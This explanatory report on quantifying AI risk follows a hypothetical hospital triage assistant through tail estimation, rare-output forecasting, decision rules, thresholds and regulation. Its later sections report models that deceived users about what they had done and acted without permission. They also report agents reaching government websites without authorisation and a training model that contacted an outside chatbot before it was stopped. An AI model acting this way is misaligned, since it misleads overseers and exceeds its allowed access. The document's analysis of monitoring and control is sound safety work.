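Extreme value theory also assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones, so the group can't use it with records of human triage to estimate losses from a faulty update.

When an organisation has no relevant losses of its own, it can use a lookalike distribution from a similar activity. Perrier suggests adding a heavier tail to allow for failures that are specific to AI:

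F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Each F gives the probability that an outcome, such as a delay, is no larger than t. The delay usually follows the old distribution, but with a small probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed one. The hospital group could use its records of human triage for F_old, but it would have to rely largely on judgment for ε because rare failures take a long time to show up. By the rule of three, 150 days without an extreme failure wouldn't rule out an ε of 2% a day.

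Perrier demonstrates the method on an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods from a warehouse and delivers them. The calculation links these stages in two ways, with a copula and with a Markov chain.

| Model | Use of AI | Mean | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | All three stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
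| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | All three stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula model, AI reduces the value at risk by 29% but raises the expected shortfall by 25%. A manager who looked only at the mean and the value at risk would conclude that AI had made the business safer. In the Markov model, AI raises all three measures.

These results show how the measures can disagree. They are not evidence that AI makes disasters more likely, because Perrier assumed that AI would bring rare, severe failures. The copula total is hard to interpret because it adds a percentage forecasting error to two lengths of time.

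Borrowing loss data from another activity works best when the two activities fail for similar reasons. Records of warehouse robot failures may help an analyst estimate the risk of other warehouse robots, but they are a poor guide to the risk of a system that gives medical advice. The analyst also needs a separate reason to think that the extreme losses are similar, since two activities can have similar everyday failures but very different disasters.

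### Stress scenarios

If the hospital group can't estimate the probability of a disaster, it can still ask whether it would survive one. In a stress scenario, an organisation assumes that a particular disaster has happened and works out the consequences in detail.

Suppose a faulty update reaches all ten sites and staff take two days to notice. At 200,000 contacts a year, about 1,100 patients would go through the faulty system. If one in twenty were urgent, about 55 would need prompt care. The group could then check whether it has enough nurses to triage by hand, whether they remember how, and how quickly the vendor could restore the old version. A rehearsal could answer some of these questions better than a simulation.

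The group can also start with a disaster and look for its causes. If it can cope with losing triage at four sites but not at five, it can ask what could disable five at once. It might find causes that nobody had listed as risks, such as a network failure or an attack on the vendor.

Stress scenarios require detailed knowledge of the organisation and people willing to imagine its failure. Their main weakness is that they don't show how likely an imagined disaster is, so the organisation can't use them alone to decide whether preparing for a faulty update is worth more than preventing leaks. People also tend to imagine disasters like the ones they remember.

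An alternative is to set money aside. Huwyler recommends a reserve of 10 to 15% of an organisation's AI operating budget, partly to cover risks that nobody has modelled. This is simple, but an AI budget has little to do with the size of a possible disaster. If the hospital group spent $3 million a year on AI, the reserve would be at most $450,000. That would cover several break-ins but less than 1% of the cost of a leak.

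### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers can study a language model's rare outputs by giving it the same query thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one response to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000.

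A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to estimate how high the highest probabilities would be among many more queries than they had tested.

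The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). In the extreme tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores.

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its previous size. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

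| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 queries. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence about a dangerous substance, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

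The researchers compared the method with one that fits a lognormal distribution to all the test queries, and so uses ordinary queries to predict the extreme ones. The lognormal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. The gap was much larger when they predicted how often queries would cross a high threshold that few or none had crossed in the test. The extreme value forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the lognormal ones by a factor of thousands.

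The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. That would be enough for the hospital group, whose vendor could in principle forecast 200,000 contacts from a test of 200, but not for a chatbot that answers billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to larger deployments, though they haven't shown this. They also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach would break that assumption, and patients who describe a new disease might too. The vendor would have to repeat the forecast after each update, as with ordinary tests.

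### Making rare outputs common

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability from the altered model

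Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the average weight of those 250 is 1/5,000. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

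They also found that a small change of wording can greatly increase the estimated risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million. Another AI model reworded the request in 25 ways, and the estimate for the most dangerous version was 28%. A developer that tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

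The very low estimates are less certain than they look. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 brute-force samples per query, which can't confirm a probability of one in eight million. They also report accurate predictions of the worst case among unseen queries, but this was a fairly easy test. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests into two sets, so most of the unseen queries were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the first set. The second set was also only about twice the size of the first.

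Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the hospital group would have to ask its vendor to do it. It also relies on another AI model to detect harmful answers. The experiments covered only single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probability of even rarer outputs, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, each closer to the unwanted output. Researchers can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of samples. If a model has a one in ten chance of passing each of nine steps, given that it passed the previous ones, the overall probability is one in a billion. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise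 underestimates more than overestimates and still works when an estimate is exactly zero.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't show how well the methods would find dangerous behaviour.

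All these methods estimate how often a model produces a given output, which is only one factor in a risk scenario. The hospital group would still have to estimate how often dangerous advice leads to harm.

### Harms without precedent

None of these methods gives a reliable probability for a harm that has never happened and doesn't resemble anything that has. The clearest example is an AI system that escapes human control. There are no past losses to extrapolate from, and it is hard to think of a convincing analogue. Developers can test for particular warning signs, such as whether a model resists being switched off, but they can still only guess how those signs would lead to a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues note that their usual starting point, the level of risk without AI, doesn't exist for this kind of scenario.

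They also think their preference for scenarios that were common in the past may be justified over a 12-month period, because new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk. That is plausible for the number of attacks, but the largest losses might well come from new kinds.

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common they can be. By the rule of three, 50 years without a certain kind of attack would give a 95% upper bound of about 6% a year. But this bound assumes that the chance has stayed constant, and analysts worry about AI because it might raise that chance.

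An organisation in this position can instead calculate how likely the harm would have to be to change its decision. Suppose that installing every update at one site a week early would cost the hospital group $100,000 a year and prevent a new kind of failure that would cost $100 million. On expected loss alone, the precaution is worthwhile if the annual chance of that failure is above one in 1,000. The group's experts might be unable to estimate the chance but still be fairly confident about whether it is above or below that threshold.

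## Deciding whether to deploy, and revising the decision

The hospital group expects the triage assistant to save it $5 million a year. The combined expected loss from malpractice claims and leaks of patient records is $650,000 a year, or $750,000 with break-ins included. A manager who compared only these amounts would deploy the assistant.

But suppose the group's board has also set a limit of 0.5% on the annual chance of losing more than $20 million. A leak would cost $50 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so under this limit the group can't deploy. Both answers are based on the same illustrative estimates and differ only because the manager and the board use different decision rules.

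### Four decision rules

Comparing costs with benefits accounts for what the group would lose by not deploying. But when the benefits are large, a manager who uses this rule may accept a high chance of disaster. The annual chance of a leak could rise to 9.7% before expected losses from leaks and claims exceeded the $5 million benefit, and the group would then lose $50 million about once a decade.

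A fixed limit on probability and severity prevents this, but it leaves out the benefits. The board would have to reject the assistant even if it saved $100 million a year. Managers also have no reason to make the assistant safer once its risk is under the limit, since a 0.49% chance is as acceptable as a 0.01% chance.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines this duty with limits. It suggests that an activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, and it treats a 1 in a million chance as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the employer has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

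The hospital group has one available. It could require a member of staff to approve any bulk copying of patient records, which would cut the last factor in the leak calculation from 0.05 to 0.01:

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 leaks a year

The approval step reduces the annual chance of a leak to 0.2% and the expected loss from leaks to $100,000. That is $400,000 less expected loss, so if the step costs $100,000 a year, the group should adopt it under either a cost-benefit rule or the British one. A second approver who cost another $150,000 and halved the remaining risk would remove only $50,000 of expected loss, so adding one would fail a cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, it is arguable whether a cost of three times the benefit is "grossly disproportionate", because the law sets no ratio.

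The group can also compare the assistant with what would happen without it. Suppose an audit finds that nurses miss about 30 emergencies a year, while tests indicate that the assistant would miss at most ten. The assistant would then be safer for patients' health but worse for their privacy, because it gives outsiders a new route to the records.

| Decision rule | Without the approval step | With the approval step |
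|---|---|---|
| Benefit exceeds expected loss | Deploy: $5 million against $650,000 | Deploy: $5 million against $250,000, plus $100,000 for the step |
| At most a 0.5% chance of losing over $20 million | Don't deploy: 1% | Deploy: 0.2% |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Don't deploy yet: a cheap safeguard is missing | Deploy if no other reasonable safeguard remains |
| No worse than nurses alone | Better for missed emergencies, worse for leaks | The same, but with less added risk of leaks |

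The board's limit covers losses from any cause, so the approval step leaves 0.3% for everything else, including a faulty update. The group has not yet estimated these other risks.

AI developers sometimes use the comparison rule too. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The argument is that withholding a model prevents little harm when criminals can use a similar one. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival model, risk can build up without anyone breaking the rule. Ten releases that each raise the total risk by 10% would multiply it by 2.6. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would avoid this.

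### Best estimates and upper bounds

The 0.2% figure assumes that outsiders try to steal the records 10 times a year. Even with the approval step, the group would reach its limit at 25 attempts a year. At 40 attempts, the chance of a leak would be 0.8%, and the group would be over its limit again.

The other inputs are also uncertain, so the table uses the 16 equally likely combinations from the earlier leak calculation, in which each input is either half its estimate or one and a half times its estimate. The group is at least 90% confident that the true chance is no higher than the 90% upper bound.

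| Annual chance of a leak | Median | Average | 90% upper bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step, about 10 attempts | 0.56% | 1% | 1.69% | 5.06% |
| Approval step, about 10 attempts | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.34% | 1.01% |
| Approval step, about 40 attempts | 0.45% | 0.8% | 1.35% | 4.05% |

With the approval step and about 10 attempts, the assistant meets the 0.5% limit if the board uses the average or the 90% upper bound, but not if it uses the 95% upper bound. With about 40 attempts, it meets the limit only if the board uses the median. A board that hadn't specified which figure to use could therefore justify either deploying the assistant or not deploying it.

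If the group wants a single best estimate, it should use the average, which is the overall chance of a leak in the coming year, allowing for what the group doesn't know. The median would stay the same however bad the worst few combinations were.

Using an upper bound makes sense when underestimating a risk would be much worse than overestimating it, as with a loss that could close a hospital. It also gives the vendor a reason to do more testing, since better evidence narrows the range. If the group used only the best estimate, a vendor with little evidence could do as well as one with thorough evidence.

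But analysts can be too cautious, especially if they use the high value for every input. Doing so for all four factors gives the 1.01% figure, which has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. With ten such factors, the result would be 58 times the best estimate, and there would be only a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten were that high. A group that rejected the assistant on that basis would keep missing 30 emergencies a year to avoid a very unlikely leak. A sensible policy would be to use averages for the cost-benefit comparison and an upper bound for the ruinous loss, and to choose the confidence level before seeing the results.

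### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries have used numerical limits for decades. Murray and colleagues cite US aviation guidance from 1988, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years.

Aviation regulators worked this number out from experience. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, the allowance for each is:

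(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at that level would have one such accident a century on average. Core damage may not harm the public, because the containment building may hold in the radioactive material. Regulators can still use core damage as a benchmark because engineers have studied how it can lead to a release.

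Testing alone can't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours, because by the rule of three that would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft needs only one of them, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers can't easily copy this method because they don't have long records of stable parts, and different models often make the same mistakes.

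A limit for AI would also need to specify whether it applies to each organization or to all of them combined. If a vendor sold the triage assistant to 1,000 hospital groups, and each had a 0.5% annual chance of a loss above $20 million, there would be about five such losses a year. Each group would be within its own limit, but a regulator might think the total was far too high.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

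A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or size of harm that triggers a decision, like the hospital board's 0.5%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give an example for advanced AI. A developer could rule that a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify either amount.

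Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of what a model can do that trigger a decision, whatever the estimated harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

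In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the higher level, Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could establish this through testing, without estimating how much crime would follow.

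That is the main advantage of capability thresholds. It is also their main weakness, because two equally capable models can carry very different risks if only one has strong safeguards. Murray and colleagues add that a capability that causes little concern alone might be dangerous in combination with another.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber thresholds in developers' frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for handling severe risks from their most capable models. They found that the thresholds were typically not based on specific accounts of how attacks would happen. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind's threshold included the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds like a risk threshold but has no number. Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. xAI relied on its models refusing harmful requests. It had not yet set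 a cyber threshold, and neither had Cohere, Naver or Nvidia.

The Berkeley researchers argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one. The researchers don't propose a definitive limit, so a developer or regulator would still have to choose the number.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose a developer will accept at most $500 million a year in added cybercrime. If experts estimate that a model at one skill level would add $300 million and a model at the next level would add $900 million, the developer can set its capability threshold at the higher level. It can then test each new model quickly without repeating the whole analysis.

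This seems the best approach while estimates of harm remain so uncertain. It also lets critics challenge the link between the capability and the harm. But the link goes out of date. If companies improve their defences, the higher skill level might add only $400 million in harm, and if criminals find new uses for the model, the lower level might add $600 million. The developer would have to revise its threshold even though neither model had changed.

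### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

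In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between the model's greater persistence and its unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

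The reported reasons for this decision all concern how the model behaved in tests. There is no public evidence that any estimate of harm influenced the decision, or that OpenAI had estimated how many users the model would mislead, what its unauthorised actions would cost, or how likely a severe accident was.

A developer can make a reasonable decision without such estimates. If a new model is more deceptive than the old one and will do similar work, it is probably riskier, and if it is also more persistent, each failure may be worse. But the developer can't tell from this comparison whether the old model was safe enough, how much the new one would have to improve, or whether the benefits of releasing it would have outweighed the harm.

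On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The company treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. This is partly because small doubts about individual claims add up. If a safety case depended on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 82%.

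On 18 November, OpenAI gave a fuller account of its release process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The process has three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model must pass a safety review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how well it does what its developers intend (its alignment) and how easily they can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outside organisations test the most capable models. The company may halt training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

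The Japanese report describes tests, reviews and layers of protection, but no limit on the probability or cost of harm. OpenAI's process therefore seems closer to the hospital group's requirement of 3,000 test cases without a failure than to its board's 0.5% limit. A test standard is easier to apply consistently, but outsiders can't tell from it how much risk OpenAI will accept.

### Comparing forecasts with what happens

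A deployment decision is provisional because some of the best evidence becomes available only after people start using the system. Under Measure 3 of the NIST framework, organisations track risks over time, including ones they didn't anticipate. Under Measure 4, they check whether their measurements work in the setting where people use the system. Manage 4 covers monitoring plans, responses to incidents and ways to take a system out of service. NIST leaves organisations to decide which results should make them revise a deployment decision. NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

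OpenAI had to revise a decision in this way in 2026. It gave some employees access to a model designed for long tasks, and they saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

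Numerical forecasts make revision easier because people can see when the forecasts are wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses barely change, analysts know they need to review the model. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

The hospital group can't test its leak estimate like this, because leaks are too rare. Suppose it thinks the annual chance of a leak is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. A year without a leak would raise its confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 51%. It will learn faster by checking the earlier steps. The group expects about two break-ins a year, so five or more in one year would be a warning, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if the forecast were right.

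Missed emergencies are common enough to check directly, but only if the group can find them. Suppose staff report four in the first year, well below the forecast maximum of ten. An independent audit of patient records then finds eight, of which staff had reported only two. This suggests that staff report about a quarter of missed emergencies, so the true number is about:

4 × 8 ÷ 2 = 16

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it is too low if obvious cases are more likely to appear in both the reports and the audit. But the group already knows of ten separate cases (four from staff and six more from the audit), so it would be unwise to assume there were no others.

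The assistant has therefore probably done worse than forecast, though still better than the nurses, who missed 30 emergencies a year. The comparison with the nurses is fair only if the group counted their errors just as thoroughly. Trends in error reports can also mislead. If managers encouraged staff to report more errors, reports might double even while the assistant was improving.

### Updating an estimate and deciding when to stop

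Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change an estimate. It has a simple form for two competing explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under explanation A ÷ chance of the evidence under explanation B)

Suppose the hospital group adopts the approval step and estimates a 90% chance that outsiders will try to steal records 10 times a year and a 10% chance that they will try 40 times. It puts the annual chance of a leak at 0.26% (0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 0.8%), so it deploys the assistant. In the next three months, security staff detect eight attempts. The chance of exactly eight is about 11% if the yearly rate is 40, but only 0.3% if it is 10. Eight attempts are therefore about 36 times as likely under the higher rate.

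The odds on the higher rate were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 36 makes them 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The group's estimate of the annual chance of a leak rises to 0.68%, which is over the board's limit, even though nobody has stolen anything. A more careful analyst would also allow for other rates and for attempts that staff didn't detect.

The group could avoid a difficult argument by agreeing in advance how many attempts should trigger a response. A trigger of eight attempts in three months would cause a false alarm in only 0.4% of quarters if the true rate were 10 a year, but it would miss the higher rate in 22% of quarters. A trigger of five would miss the higher rate in only 3% of quarters but cause a false alarm in 11%.

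It could use both. Five attempts might prompt an investigation, which takes little effort, and eight might lead the group to disconnect the assistant from the patient database. Withdrawing the assistant completely should require stronger evidence, because withdrawal has its own risks. If nurses miss 30 emergencies a year and the assistant misses 16, each month without it would lead to about one more missed emergency.

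The group also has to be able to act quickly once it reaches a trigger. 日本時事新聞 reports an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI model in training had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the task. OpenAI can now reportedly stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this doesn't help much while people are still deciding whether to give that instruction.

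### CENTRY and continuous risk budgets

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to automate much of this revision. Their model, published in November, continually estimates a deployed system's risk and compares it with a budget. They define risk (R) as expected loss and divide it among three sources: the system's datasets, its hardware, and its models and algorithms. Each has a budget (B), and the system is acceptable if:

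R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models) ≤ B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

CENTRY works in a repeating cycle. It predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate which of the three sources could explain the difference. It then updates its estimates and can restrict the component that seems responsible. For the hospital group, a run of odd triage decisions after a model update might raise the estimated risk from the model, and CENTRY could switch back to the previous version.

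The evidence for CENTRY is theoretical. Banerjee and Raju prove results, each under stated assumptions, about how well it stays within budget, how quickly it detects problems and how often it raises false alarms, and they give one illustrative example. This is a reasonable start for a new method, but it doesn't show how well CENTRY would work in a real hospital, where the assumptions might not hold.

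CENTRY also can't measure harm directly. It infers risk from the system's behaviour, so somebody has to specify how bad each outcome would be and set the budgets. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this, and caution that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify which component is responsible. Some risks don't come from any of the three. If attempts to steal records rose from 10 a year to 40, the cause would be criminals outside the system. The researchers allow for extra sources of risk, but the group would have to identify and add this one.

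The budget rule has two further weaknesses. It compares only the totals, so one component can exceed its own budget if the others are far enough below theirs. It also limits expected loss but not extreme losses. With a total budget of $1 million a year, the hospital group could deploy the assistant without the approval step, because the expected loss is $650,000, even though the chance of a catastrophic loss would be twice what its board allows.

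## How descriptive and prescriptive frameworks change high-stakes decisions

If a regulator applied the hospital board's limit to every hospital, the annual chance of losing more than $20 million could not exceed 0.5%. Considering only leaks, the triage assistant with its approval step would meet this limit using the group's average estimate or its 90% upper bound, but not using its 95% upper bound. A hospital that could choose its own method could therefore determine whether the assistant passed, even though it could not change the limit.

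### Four things a rule can fix

A rule can fix the process an organisation follows, the method it uses to calculate risk, the limit it has to meet, and who checks the work. Most frameworks fix some of these and leave others open, so calling a whole framework descriptive or prescriptive obscures which ones it fixes.

| | Process | Method of calculation | Limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST AI RMF** | Outlined, but optional | Open | The organisation's own | Nobody has to |
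| **EU AI Act, Article 9** | Fixed | Mostly open | The provider's own, with test thresholds set in advance | Often the provider, though national authorities can step in |
| **EU code of practice** | Fixed in detail | State of the art, otherwise open | The developer's own, with a safety margin | The European Commission, and usually outside evaluators |
| **Developers' frontier safety frameworks** | The developer's own | Mostly capability tests | The developer's own | Mostly the developer's leaders |

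In every row, the organisation that wants to deploy the system sets the limit. Lawmakers have been much readier to prescribe process.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) call this kind of law management-based regulation. It requires a company to plan, monitor and document its own precautions, which regulators or auditors may then inspect. They put the EU Act's risk management duties in this group, but the Act also contains what they call guardrails, such as its ban on social scoring and its standards for the statistical properties of training data. They note that NIST's framework follows the same cycle of planning, acting and checking as management-based rules, but is voluntary.

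### The hospital's triage file

If the hospital group follows NIST's framework, its file on the assistant will record the likelihood and size of each harm, the group's risk tolerance, the risks it hasn't measured and its reasons for going ahead. The group could record the likelihood of the leak as either "0.2% a year" or "low". Its managers decide whether to go ahead, and nobody outside the group can use the framework to stop them.

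Under the EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor holds most of the file, which contains the foreseeable risks, the test results and the vendor's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor would record a leak as a threat to patients' privacy rather than a $50 million loss, because the Act protects people, not hospital budgets. A national authority can demand the file and order the vendor to fix or withdraw the assistant. If the hospital group has reason to think that the assistant endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority.

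The EU code and the developers' frameworks apply to the general-purpose model that the vendor may have built the assistant on. The model's risk file would probably not mention triage, because these documents deal with catastrophes and the assistant would miss emergencies one at a time. The developer could withhold the model or the Commission could restrict it, and either decision could leave the hospital without its assistant, whatever the hospital's own estimates were.

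A fully prescriptive rule might instead require an independent laboratory to pick 3,000 urgent cases that the vendor had never seen. The assistant would fail if it marked even one of them as non-urgent. The file would be a single test report, which any inspector could check.

But the rule could easily produce a bad decision. If the group has 10,000 urgent contacts a year and the assistant misses ten of them, its error rate is 0.1%. Its chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule would almost certainly reject the assistant, even though it misses only a third as many emergencies as the nurses do.

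### The case for leaving rules open

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to know the right rule in advance. One law may have to cover film recommendations, driverless cars and chatbots. A fixed rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. If a regulator banned developers from using data on race, a model could still learn to discriminate by using postcode as a proxy, and the ban might stop the developer from detecting it.

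Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer developed the underlying theory in 2003. Roughly, a regulator should prescribe equipment or procedures when firms are alike, set performance standards when results are easy to measure, and make firms do their own planning when neither is true. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the same test as any other brake. The triage assistant is more like the brake than like a chatbot, since it has one job and its errors can be counted. A fixed test therefore suits the assistant better than it suits the general-purpose model underneath, provided the pass mark is sensible.

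Fixed rules also go out of date. Suppose lawmakers in 2024 had required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of the Cybench hacking tasks. GPT-4o solved 12.5% then, so that threshold would have seemed high. The leading models of late 2026 probably all score far above it, so regulators could no longer use the rule to distinguish between them.

A legal cap can also create false precision. SaferAI's 90% range for ransomware losses at smaller companies ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. To apply a cap of $500 million, someone would have to pick one figure from that range and treat it as the answer.

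Companies can also learn to pass a test without achieving its purpose. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the US laboratory emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A vendor could also get a misleading pass without cheating. If every prescribed triage case were in fluent English, the assistant in the earlier example could meet the standard and still make its 400 dangerous errors a year with patients who aren't fluent in English.

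There is some evidence that compulsory planning works. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan for it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt safety plans. They caution that such results are never guaranteed. Unlike those requirements, NIST's framework has no legal force, and its effects would be harder to measure because nobody tracks how often many AI harms occur.

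### The case for fixing them

If ten hospital groups each choose their own units, confidence level and tolerance, a regulator can't tell which is taking the most risk. Without a rule for how to calculate risk, an auditor can check that a group did a calculation, but has no standard for saying it was the wrong one.

A company that sets its own limit can move it when a product is ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, released in August, omitted them. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a company bound by somebody else's limit could not have dropped it.

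A common limit would also reduce the pressure from competitors. Several developers' frameworks measure risk relative to what rivals offer, or allow weaker safeguards if a rival has none, so all their standards can fall. A common limit would prevent this, but only among developers under the regulator's authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that static thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

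None of this determines which numerical limit a regulator should choose. A limit that is too loose would officially permit every developer to take the same excessive risk, and one that is too strict would keep useful systems off the market.

### A reactor study that its sponsor disowned

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used event trees and fault trees to trace how two plants could fail, and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In the summary, they estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a single event. The comparison left out people who would die of cancer years later.

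A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable.

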